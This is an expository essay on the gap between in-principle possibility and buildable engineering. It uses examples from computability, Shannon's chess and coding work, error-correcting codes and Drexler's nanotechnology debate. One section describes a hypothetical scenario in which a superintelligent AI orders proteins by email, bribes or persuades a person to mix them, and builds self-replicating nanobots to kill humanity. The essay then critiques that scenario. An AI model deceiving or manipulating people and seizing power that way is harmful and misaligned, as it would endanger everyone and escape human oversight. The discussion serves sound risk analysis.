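# Whether arguments from possibility in principle can support engineering claims about AI capabilities

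## Possible in principle and buildable in practice

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on what a machine could do in principle. An argument from possibility in principle concludes that something can exist or happen, without giving a method, cost or date for bringing it about. An engineering claim is the stronger claim that people can build a system with stated abilities and reliability, using stated resources and methods that exist or are in sight. People easily shift between the two because the word "can" covers both. "A computer can do that" may mean that no law of nature or mathematics prevents it, or that a company could deliver it next year.

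A typical dispute starts when one person argues that a program with some ability must exist in principle, perhaps because human brains have the ability and brains are physical objects. Another person asks to see such a program. To the first person this sounds like a refusal to follow a proof, while the second hears only a promise that someone will eventually build the program.

The physicist David Deutsch wrote for the Oxford Martin School in 2012, "Despite this long record of failure, AGI must be possible." AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Deutsch based his claim on the universality of computation, the principle that some program on a general-purpose computer can imitate anything the laws of physics require an object to do, in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. He also thought that the field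 had made no progress in sixty years. The two claims are compatible because a program can be possible even if nobody has managed to write it.

### Rules that people write and numbers that training sets

Symbolic AI consists of explicit facts and rules that people write down and a program manipulates. Given the rule "if an object is a tyre, then its colour is black" and the fact that object 17 is a tyre, the program derives that object 17 is black. Anyone can find a rule in the file and correct it. A muddy tyre looks brown, so the programmer adds an exception for mud, and then needs rules about how things get muddy. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, used the tyre example to argue that code holding all such facts would grow so long that nobody could follow it. The best-known attempt to write common sense down by hand is Cyc, a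 project that began in the 1980s.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A programmer who wants one to recognise tyres in pictures does not write a description of tyres. Each picture enters as a list of brightness values, one per pixel. The network's first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs a single number, which she treats as the probability that the picture shows a tyre. While the weights are random, that number is unrelated to whether the picture shows a tyre.

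Training makes the network's output meaningful. The programmer collects, say, ten thousand pictures that people have already sorted into tyres and other things. Given a picture of a tyre, the network might output 0.30 when the right answer is 1. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the output, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that helps. The same picture now gives perhaps 0.31. After many such steps, the network is usually right about pictures outside the collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of such a network may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns. The leading general-purpose AI systems are trained by the same procedure on a vast scale, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

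Hand-written rules and trained models are both programs. The statement "some program recognises tyres" is therefore true if either kind can recognise them, and it does not support one over the other. A defender of hand-written rules has to show that people can write rules that recognise tyres.

### Grades of possibility

Several claims of increasing strength lie between "the idea is consistent" and "it works every day at a known price," and different things would prove each one wrong.

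| Grade | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Not contradictory | The description of the system is consistent | A contradiction in the description |
| Allowed by physics | No law of nature forbids such a system | A law that it would break |
| Computable | Some program always finishes and always gives the right answer | A proof that no program does |
| Computable with feasible resources | Some such program needs only the time and memory that people could supply | A proof that every such program needs far more |
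| Findable by a known method | A method that people already have leads to the program | Failure of the method with the data and computing power in question |
| Built once | A working example exists | Evidence of a trick, such as a hidden human operator |
| Built reliably at a stated cost | The system succeeds at a stated rate for a stated price | Failures or bills above the stated figures |

A description of an AI capability can be logically consistent even if no program could have that capability. One example is an AI code reviewer that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Every program either stops or runs forever, so the description contains no contradiction, and a complete list of right answers exists as a mathematical object. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can produce the whole list. Zhao (2026) uses this case in *Why Code, Why Now* to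 distinguish what is expressible from what is computable. A task is expressible within a class of functions if the class contains a function with the right answer for every input, even if no one could calculate that function or discover it from data. Zhao notes that if the class contains all functions, every yes-or-no task is expressible, so calling such a task expressible rules nothing out.

General intelligence is the obvious example of something physics allows, because human brains have it and break no physical laws. Even this example is a little less certain than it looks. As *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out, physical theories generalise from a finite number of observations and cannot be proved; people believed for nearly two thousand years that heavier objects fall faster.

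Philosophers disagree about the step from physics to computation. Deutsch moves directly from one to the other, while *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the step, arguing that AGI would require a model of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If that is right, a brain can be entirely physical and still be impossible for any program to reproduce. Conversely, a task can be computable even though no machine in this universe could ever finish it, because Turing's notion of a computable task sets no limit on time or memory.

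Perfect chess is possible in principle but not buildable in practice, at least by the obvious method. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) observed that a machine could in principle examine every line of play to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best move. This procedure would eventually finish, because the rules guarantee that every game ends. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, which makes roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, and a game lasts about 40 pairs, giving $10^{120}$ lines of play. Shannon calculated that a machine examining a million lines a second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. His alternative, a dictionary giving the right move for every position, would need about $10^{43}$ entries.

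The $10^{120}$ is the computation required by one method of playing perfect chess, and not necessarily the least required, since some games have a shortcut. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column holds a single one, so the player to move should cut the pile of 3 down to 1, which makes every column even. Shannon reported that someone had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly, but he knew of no such formula for chess and doubted that there was one.

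Theorists have a standard definition of what is feasible. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that they call a program efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as $n^2$, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like $2^n$. His example of exponential growth is a search through all possible mathematical proofs 1,000 symbols long. With two symbols to choose from, there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, too many for a computer to check before the stars burn out. *Feasible constructivism* (2026) proposes the same standard, known as polynomial time, as the meaning of "possible in practice" within mathematics, partly because a limit based on a particular agent's resources would reflect only that agent's limitations.

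An engineer, however, works with the resources of a particular agent, usually her employer. Aaronson admits that feasibility in theory doesn't always match feasibility in practice. A program that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential, but in practice it would be far faster than a polynomial program that takes $n^{10000}$. For a problem of size 1,000, the exponential program needs about one step and the polynomial program needs $10^{30000}$. So a program that is feasible in theory may be beyond an engineer's resources, and vice versa, though the two usually agree.

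A function can also be fast to compute but impossible to learn from examples. A short program can encrypt messages with a fixed secret key almost instantly, but if the cipher is secure, nobody can train a network to imitate it from examples of messages and their encrypted versions, however many there are. Zhao gives cryptographic functions as the standard example of tasks that are computable but cannot be learned. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists three requirements for a learning task, joined by arrows: computable, tractable and scalable. The arrows show the order of the requirements and are not logical implications, since every tractable task is computable but many computable tasks are not tractable.

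Shannon's plan for chess gave programmers a known method they could start work from, which the proof that perfect play exists did not. He gave up perfect play and designed a program that would look a few moves ahead, score each resulting position and choose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well. The score came from a heuristic, a hand-written rule that is often useful but not guaranteed to be right: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for features such as doubled pawns. Shannon did not have the machine to run the program, and he called some of the numbers rough estimates.

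Building a system once proves that it can be built, but showing that it performs reliably at a stated cost is harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent (a system that acts with little human help) found 77% of the security flaws present in real software in one competition. That figure doesn't include the cost per flaw or the success rate on other software, and the report warns that test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Chess programs now meet the harder standard, since one that runs on an ordinary phone beats the best human players almost every time. General-purpose AI systems meet it for some work, but according to the report, current techniques cannot reduce their failure rates to the level many high-stakes uses require.

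### What an engineering claim adds

The difference shows up plainly in symbols. A claim of existence has this form:

$$\exists P\ \forall x:\ P(x)=T(x)$$

There is a program $P$ such that, for every input $x$, its output is the right answer for task $T$. The formula has no letter for a person, a sum of money or a date. An engineering claim has several more letters. Team $A$, using method $M$ and spending at most $C$, will by date $D$ have built a program that succeeds in at least a share $r$ of the cases that come up under conditions $E$:

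$$\exists P:\ \mathrm{Builds}(A,M,P;C,D)\ \wedge\ \Pr_{x\sim E}[P(x)=T(x)]\ \geq\ r$$

An engineering claim might be that six engineers will spend $50,000 to train a network by June that is right about 99% of the pictures from a camera on a tyre factory's production line. Each of these details matters. If the pictures are instead photographs of roadside rubbish at night, the claim may well be false, even though the program is the same.

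Whether a flawless program can exist and whether a team can build one that usually works are separate questions. A flawless program may exist that no team will ever find, and a program that succeeds 99% of the time may already exist for a task that no program can do flawlessly. Doubters confuse the two questions as readily as enthusiasts do. In the nineteenth century Edgar Allan Poe examined a famous touring chess automaton and correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside. Part of his reasoning was that a real machine would never lose, and this one sometimes did. Shannon called that a non sequitur, because Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally.

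The claim that some team will someday build a system with a given capability, by some method and at some cost, resembles an engineering claim but isn't one, because it doesn't specify the team, method, cost or date. No failed attempt can refute it, since each attempt involves a particular team, method and budget, and the next one might succeed.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof depends on how a claim is worded. If a speaker claims only that nothing known rules a system out, the doubter has to find an obstacle, as Turing did for the perfect code reviewer. If the speaker claims that a suitable program must exist, he has to prove it. If he claims that his company can build it, he has to provide a method, a budget, a date and a success rate, and the doubter can simply ask for them. Problems arise when someone gets agreement to the weakest claim and then uses it to support the strongest.

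*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave AI its name, contains claims about both what is possible in principle and what can be done in practice on its first page. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. On that basis they asked for ten men and two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems. The summer could have failed even if the conjecture were true, or produced something useful even if it were false in general. They recognized some of this gap. They thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write the programs, more than any lack of machine capacity, and they dismissed trying every possible answer in turn as inefficient.

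Two people can seem to contradict each other when one means "possible in principle" and the other means "buildable in practice". Suppose they are arguing about whether hand-written rules could recognise tyres in photographs. One says that suitable rules exist, which is true because there are only finitely many photographs of a given size, and a list could give the correct label for each. The other says that nobody could write such a list, which is also true, since even for black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 dots it would have about $10^{308}$ entries. They have no factual disagreement until one of them proposes a shorter set of rules and a way to find it.

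It is hard to say how much an argument from possibility supports conclusions about what people can build. In his essay, Deutsch argued from the universality of computation that AGI must be possible. He then considered the idea that a machine could turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and compared it to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. Systems trained on examples and rewards now pass licensing exams in law and medicine. Whether they are on the way to AGI in his sense is disputed, but the universality of computation had not helped him guess which method would get that far.

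By 2012, sixty years of failed projects had not shown that machines would never pass those exams. Strictly, each failure refutes only an engineering claim about its own team, method, budget and date. Anyone who draws a wider lesson has to argue that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones in whatever made them fail.

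## Bare proofs, detailed designs and working machines

Some arguments from possibility in principle only prove that a thing exists. Others also give a number for the best achievable result, or a design detailed enough to criticize. Mathematics, telecommunications and nanotechnology offer older examples than AI, and the outcomes of some are known, so we can check how useful those arguments were.

### An irrational number raised to an irrational power

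A rational number is a fraction of whole numbers, such as 3/4. The square root of 2 is irrational, because no such fraction equals it. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power give a rational result? Take $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$, which is about 1.63. It is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, the answer is yes, with $\sqrt2$ as both base and exponent. If it is irrational, use it as the base and raise it to the power $\sqrt2$:

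$$\left(\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}\right)^{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2^{\,\sqrt2\times\sqrt2}=\sqrt2^{\,2}=2$$

Two is rational, so the answer is yes again.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't show which of its two candidate pairs of numbers works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* points out, choosing between them means finding out whether $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ is rational. Mathematicians call a proof like this non-constructive.

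A constructive proof specifies the pair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives $\sqrt2$ and $\log_2 9$, the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9 (about 3.17). Raising $\sqrt2$ to that power gives the square root of 9, which is 3. And $\log_2 9$ is irrational, because if it were a fraction $m/n$, then $2^m$, which is even, would equal $9^n$, which is odd. The number $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ from the original question is irrational too, so the second candidate was the right one. That follows from a theorem Rodion Kuzmin proved in 1930, which is much harder than anything in the short proof.

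Constructivists are mathematicians who read "there exists" as "we can construct". They object to the step "it is either rational or irrational". On their view, a person may assert "P or Q" only when able to prove one of the two, which nobody can do for an unsettled question. L.E.J. Brouwer, the Dutch founder of the best-known constructivist school, argued in 1908 that the rule "every statement is either true or false" amounts to assuming that every mathematical problem has a solution. Constructivists do accept some proofs by contradiction. The usual proof that $\sqrt2$ is irrational assumes that some fraction equals $\sqrt2$, derives a contradiction and concludes that there is no such fraction. They accept this proof because its conclusion doesn't claim that any object exists.

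Mathematicians argued bitterly for a while over whether a proof could show that something exists without producing it. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that certain algebraic systems always have a finite set of building blocks, but he did not produce the blocks. His colleague Paul Gordan replied, "That is not Mathematics. That is Theology." Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, later said that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

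The distinction is useful even to those who, like most mathematicians, side with Hilbert. The short proof establishes that such a pair exists, so there is no point in trying to prove otherwise. It gives someone who needs the pair two candidates, more than many existence proofs provide, but no way of choosing between them. Even a method that is certain to work may be impractical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone searching an endless list of zeros and ones after proving that the entries cannot all be zero. Checking them one at a time is bound to turn up a one, but perhaps not before the end of the universe. Shannon's exhaustive procedure for perfect chess is impractical for the same reason.

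### Shannon's coding theorem

Two years before his chess paper, Shannon published a theorem that falls between a bare existence proof and a recipe. It concerns messages sent over a noisy line. Suppose the line carries zeros and ones, and noise flips each one independently with probability 11%. The obvious remedy is to repeat each bit. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, about 3.4% of the bits still come out wrong. With five repetitions, 1.1% do. More repetition makes errors rarer but transmission slower, and it seemed that driving the error rate to zero would drive the speed to zero as well.

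Shannon proved in 1948 that this is false. Every such line has a capacity, a speed below which errors can be as rare as anyone likes without any further loss of speed. For a line that flips a fraction $p$ of its bits, the capacity is

$$C = 1 - H(p),\qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With $p=0.11$, $H(p)$ is $0.11\times3.18+0.89\times0.168$, or almost exactly 0.5. The capacity is therefore about half a bit per use, so it takes about two transmitted bits to carry one bit of message.

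The formula comes from counting. Suppose the sender transmits 10,000 bits at a time and noise flips about 1,100 of them. There are roughly $2^{5000}$ ways to choose which bits flip, so each transmitted string may arrive as any of about $2^{5000}$ strings, out of $2^{10000}$ possible strings. The receiver can tell the messages apart only if these groups don't overlap, and there is room for only about $2^{10000}/2^{5000}=2^{5000}$ groups. Each transmission can therefore carry at most about 5,000 bits of message.

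We still have to show that a code can get close to this ceiling. Sender and receiver share a codebook, which assigns a 10,000-bit string (a codeword) to every possible message. Shannon's idea was to fill the codebook at random. Suppose the sender wants to convey 4,500 bits at a time, a little below capacity. The codebook then has $2^{4500}$ codewords, with every bit chosen by a coin toss. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received string in at most 1,225 places.

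The receiver can fail in two ways. Noise may flip more than 1,225 bits, which happens about four times in 100,000, or a wrong codeword may lie close to the received string. At most $2^{5365}$ strings lie that close, so a particular wrong codeword, being random, is among them with a probability of no more than $2^{5365}/2^{10000}=2^{-4635}$. There are fewer than $2^{4500}$ wrong codewords, so the probability that any of them lies that close is below $2^{-135}$, which is negligible. Averaged over all possible codebooks, the receiver therefore fails about four times in 100,000. At least one codebook must do as well as the average, and longer strings can make the failure rate as low as anyone wants.

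That last step is non-constructive, since it doesn't identify the good codebook. But Shannon remarked that his argument wasn't a pure existence proof, though it shared some of the deficiencies of one. At most one codebook in a hundred can have a failure rate a hundred times the average, so an engineer who tossed the coins would almost certainly get a good one. The proof still doesn't supply a code that a machine could decode, because the codebook would have more than $10^{1354}$ entries and the receiver would have to compare each incoming string with all of them. Shannon added that, apart from trivial and limiting cases, nobody had written down an explicit series of codes approaching the limit. He suspected this was because it is difficult to describe explicitly something that behaves as if it were random.

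### Forty-five years to a practical code

For the next couple of decades, according to Costello and Forney's *Channel Coding* (2006), most researchers used algebra to build codes whose codewords differed from one another as much as possible. The Voyager spacecraft of 1977 and the compact disc both used such codes as part of their systems, but the codes stayed well short of Shannon's limit. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. Irwin Jacobs, who was in the audience, waved an integrated circuit and said that it was the future of coding.

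Robert Gallager, a doctoral student at MIT, had already invented a good answer around 1960, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. A parity check is a rule that a group of bits must contain an even number of ones. If a check covers four bits and the receiver is sure that three of them are 1, 0 and 1, the fourth must be 0. If the receiver is only fairly sure of the three, the check still makes 0 more likely than 1. In Gallager's codes, each check covers few bits and each bit belongs to few checks. The decoder starts with a probability for every bit, uses the checks to revise the probabilities, and repeats until they settle. It doesn't have to compare the string with every codeword, and the work in each round grows only in proportion to the string's length.

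Researchers largely forgot the idea for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney attribute the early neglect to the decoder, which was much too complex for the electronics of the 1960s and 1970s, but they can't readily explain why the neglect lasted until the mid-1990s. The company Codex started in 1962 with rights to work on Gallager's codes, among others, and never seriously considered building them.

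In 1993 Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design, presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva with Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima. A turbo encoder adds two sets of check bits to the message, computing the second set from a shuffled copy. Two decoders then work on the message in turn, each passing the other only its new information about each bit. Many in the audience assumed that the inventors had mismeasured the codes' performance, but other laboratories confirmed the results within a year.

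Engineers measure a code's distance from Shannon's limit in decibels, by how much more signal power it needs than the theoretical minimum. On the standard model of a noisy radio link, with one wrong bit in 100,000, the turbo code needed about 0.7 decibels (17%) more power than the minimum. NASA's standard code needed about 45% more power than the turbo code for roughly the same decoding effort. Turbo codes revived interest in Gallager's codes, and a later LDPC code came within 0.04 decibels of the limit (1% more power) in simulation, using blocks of ten million bits. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) points out that "implementable does not necessarily mean practical." For example, a receiver has to wait for the whole block before it can finish decoding, which is a long wait for a telephone call.

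Simulations and measurements are still not proofs. According to Costello and Forney, as of 2006 nobody had proved that LDPC codes can get arbitrarily close to capacity on any channel except one that loses bits without flipping them. Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, published in 2009, came with a method for constructing them, a fast decoder and a proof that also covers channels that flip bits.

Polar codes are easiest to follow on a line that loses half its bits, where the receiver can see which ones are missing. To send two bits, $u_1$ and $u_2$, the sender transmits their sum (0 if they are equal, 1 if not) and then $u_2$ itself. The receiver works out $u_1$ first, which requires both transmissions to arrive and so fails 75% of the time. Once the receiver has $u_1$, either transmission is enough to recover $u_2$, so this step fails 25% of the time. This turns two equally unreliable positions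 into a worse one and a better one. Repeating the process on pairs of these gives failure rates of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many rounds almost every position is either nearly useless or nearly perfect, and the share of nearly perfect ones approaches one half, the capacity of the line. The sender puts the message in the nearly perfect positions and fills the rest with zeros. The first polar codes did worse than LDPC codes at practical lengths, although 5G phones now use both.

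In the meantime, the theorem gave engineers a target, a ceiling and a reason to keep looking. The target let anyone in 1971 calculate how much room for improvement remained. The ceiling spared engineers some hopeless projects. For example, a well-known code by Richard Hamming, which Shannon included as an example in his 1948 paper, encodes four message bits in seven transmitted bits, or 0.57 message bits per use of the line. On a line that flips 11% of its bits the capacity is 0.5, so no decoder can make that code reliable.

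The theorem did not provide a code or a decoder, or any way to predict when they would arrive. Costello and Forney attribute the eventual success to new kinds of codes and to circuits that had become about a million times faster since 1971, and nobody could have predicted either from the theorem. The proof was some guide to method, because it showed that typical random codes are good. Gallager and a few others therefore looked for random-looking codes with a manageable decoder, while most of the field went on maximising the differences between codewords.

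### Designs for machines that nobody can make yet

The engineer Eric Drexler tried to turn arguments from possibility into a discipline he calls exploratory engineering. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compares it to conceptual design, the first phase of ordinary engineering, but done for a different purpose. An exploratory design leads to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, as Nesov explains in *Exploratory Engineering*, rather than to a product.

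The method allows the designer to use only mature science. *Theoretical Applied Science*, which defends the approach under another of Drexler's names for it, excludes wormholes because the physics is too new. It also excludes breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting, which would need a predictive theory that scientists don't have. The designer must also leave wide margins. Suppose the best calculations put the strength of a part between 40 and 100 units. An ordinary engineer would need a more precise figure, but an exploratory engineer designs a machine that loads the part with only 4 units, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. The machine will be poor by the standards of whoever eventually builds one, but this is acceptable because the designer claims only that future technology can do at least this well.

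Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets is the model case. In 1903 he published the argument that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach space. Its core is an equation for the speed a rocket gains:

$$\Delta v = u\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $u$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ the mass at launch and $m_1$ the mass after the fuel has gone. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much at launch as on arrival. Burning hydrogen and oxygen raises the exhaust speed to about 4.4 kilometres per second and lowers the ratio to 8.5, which is difficult but conceivable to build. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance systems. The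 first satellite reached orbit 54 years after he published the equation.

Drexler applied the method to molecular manufacturing, machinery that builds objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) has chapters on bearings, gears, pumps and a computer made of sliding rods, all of them a few atoms to a few thousand atoms across. The rods are an example of conservative design, because moving parts are easier to analyse at that scale than electronics, even though electronics might well work better. The claimed performance is still very high. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the proposal, lists among Drexler's claims computers performing $10^{16}$ instructions per second per watt and factories able to double their own capital stock in less than $10^4$ seconds (under three hours).

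Wide margins protect a design against errors in known quantities, but not against a step that fails altogether. The risk from such failures depends on whether the design needs only one of several options to work or all of its parts. If any of ten tools would do a job, and each has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%. If a machine needs ten parts to work, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance that the machine works is 11%. Molecular manufacturing has a lot of both kinds of uncertainty, since there are many candidate reactions to choose from, but a factory needs a great many things to work at once.

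Drexler describes his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage that appears in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. Some of his allies gave dates, though, which don't follow from physical law. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes models showing that molecular manufacturing breaks no physical law. It also puts the products "a few decades away", which the models don't support.

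### Drexler, Smalley and the National Research Council

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between them in a chemistry magazine. Smalley had argued in 2001 that a machine placing atoms one by one would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around the reaction, that the fingers would not fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that none of his proposals used such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines) also work without fingers.

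Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had in mind a kind of enzyme that works without water, Smalley wanted to know its chemistry. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the reactants together, and holding them in place would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction produced the wrong thing, the designer would change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley thought the list of reactions that work reliably in this way would be "a very, very short list", because pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one.

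The real disagreement was about the length of that list, which was a question for experiment. Drexler had calculations for some reactions, and Smalley had a chemist's experience of how often reactions go wrong, but neither had a tested list. Smalley ended by treating Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, since Tsiolkovsky had no working strategy for building an engine either. Drexler's lack of one shows only that he was not yet making an engineering claim. Drexler also went beyond what his designs could support when he wrote that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament, which assumes that some country could develop it soon enough to matter to defence planners.

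The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review that the US Congress had requested, gave both sides some support. The committee found that self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place by themselves, was already feasible for materials and simple devices. It also explained that self-assembly alone would not scale because, without error correction, the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts. If each join has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a product with a million joins comes out perfect only about 37% of the time.

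The committee reported that the technical arguments for Drexler's factories used accepted science, and it found no error in the physics. It compared the arguments with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets, which have since become an industry, and with studies of space elevators hung from carbon cables, which nobody has built. The committee could not tell which of these molecular manufacturing would resemble, because too few experiments had tested the key ideas. Showing that a structure would be stable, it wrote, "does not tell one how to build it". It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed or the energy efficiency of such factories, or the best line of research towards them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

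Living cells show that molecular machines of some kind are possible, as the physicist Richard Jones accepts in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (Soft Machines). But cells use soft, flexible parts in water and exploit the jostling of the molecules around them, whereas Drexler's designs are stiff and dry and have to resist it. A working example of one design is weaker evidence for a very different design than for a similar one.

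### Could an AI build it?

Drexler's work is also used in arguments about the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, described a scenario in 2022. The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which assemble themselves into a primitive factory. The factory builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny robots made of diamond-like material that run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. The robots spread around the world, enter people's bloodstreams and then all strike at once.

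Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, and said that he used nanotechnology as his example because there were detailed analyses of what is physically attainable. This is Drexler's standard, but Drexler's lower bound is on what machines could do if somebody had the tools to make them, while Yudkowsky's is on what a particular agent could make, starting with today's laboratories and mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky therefore needs the further premise that the AI could find a path to the tools quickly, mostly by thinking. *Nanosystems* doesn't establish that premise. Its last part discusses possible paths, but Drexler told Smalley that following one would take a multistage, coordinated engineering effort.

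titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, attacked this premise. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, and who warns readers that this is not the same as being an expert on the topic. The earliest use of "diamondoid bacteria" that titotal could find online was a tweet from September 2021, so there is no scientific literature under that name. The nearest real field is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the attempt to build diamond-like structures by pressing molecules into place with a very fine tip. Theorists had simulated sets of tools for the job in some detail. Experimenters had got much less far. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, whom titotal consulted, led a group that managed to flip pairs of atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone, but did not get as far as building anything out of diamond. titotal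 expected machine learning to speed up the simulations but thought it unlikely that even a very capable AI could invent the technology in a short time.

However, very few people ever worked on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, so their slow progress is weak evidence about what a large effort would achieve, let alone one by something much more intelligent. Yudkowsky also points out that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, a step his scenario needs, and that the AI system AlphaFold 2 then largely solved the problem. That is a fair point against people who are quick to call a problem impossible. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over decades, and there is no comparable collection of measurements for diamond-building tools.

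The disagreement is mainly about how much laboratory work an AI could replace with calculation. A new error-correcting code is easy to check, because anyone with a computer can test it in simulation, and the simulated noise closely matches real noise. An AI that could think of turbo codes could also have checked them within the day. A molecular tool is harder to check, because the simulations rely on approximations, and someone has to make the tip, keep it clean and find out what it does. If calculation proves reliable enough to skip most of this work, Yudkowsky's premise becomes much more plausible. Otherwise, the AI's research can go only as fast as its laboratory experiments.

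Refuting the nanotechnology scenario would not refute the wider worry about AI risk. titotal acknowledges this, describing the post as an investigation of only one method. Yudkowsky would say that an AI that couldn't build diamond robots would find something else, such as a modified virus. That may be true, but the argument would then have to rest on those alternatives and not on the designs in *Nanosystems*.

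### What each kind of support licenses

A bare existence proof is a good reason to stop trying to prove that something is impossible and start looking for it. It isn't a reason to expect success, because it contains no estimate of how hard the search will be. For example, the short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational gives no indication of how long it would take to determine whether $\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}$ is rational.

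A theorem like Shannon's supports stronger engineering claims, because it puts a number on what is attainable. In 1950 a telephone company could have justified a research budget by calculating how much it would gain if its codes reached capacity. It could also have refused to pay anyone who promised to exceed capacity. But the theorem would not have justified signing a contract to deliver a near-capacity code by 1960, and with the electronics of the time the company would have lost money on one.

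A detailed design based on known physics justifies experiments on whichever step looks weakest. For molecular manufacturing, that meant testing a handful of reactions, which is roughly what the National Research Council recommended. Such a design can also justify precautions. A government can reasonably start watching for a weapon before anyone has built a working one, and a modest probability of a very large harm is reason enough to spend some money. But the government needs some estimate of the probability and timing, which the design can't provide.

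A working machine proves that it can be built. After other laboratories reproduced the 1993 results, nobody could sensibly deny that practical codes could come close to Shannon's limit. Engineers then argued about delay, chip area and the rare errors that remained.

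## Proofs that a suitable program exists

Many arguments about AI prove, more or less rigorously, that a program with some ability exists. One of the oldest needs almost no mathematics, because it relies on a hypothetical machine with every reply written down in advance.

### A table of every reply

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described this machine in 1956, in the preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers they edited. They were discussing the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. A machine could in principle hold a dictionary with a reply for every possible conversation up to that point, and look up what to say next. They wrote that with a suitable dictionary the machine would pass, but it would not be thinking in the ordinary sense.

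The philosopher Ned Block worked out the details in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Only finitely many conversations could be typed in an hour, so a very large and patient team could in principle list those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as a single person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

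Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" because any intelligence in its replies came from the team. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead.

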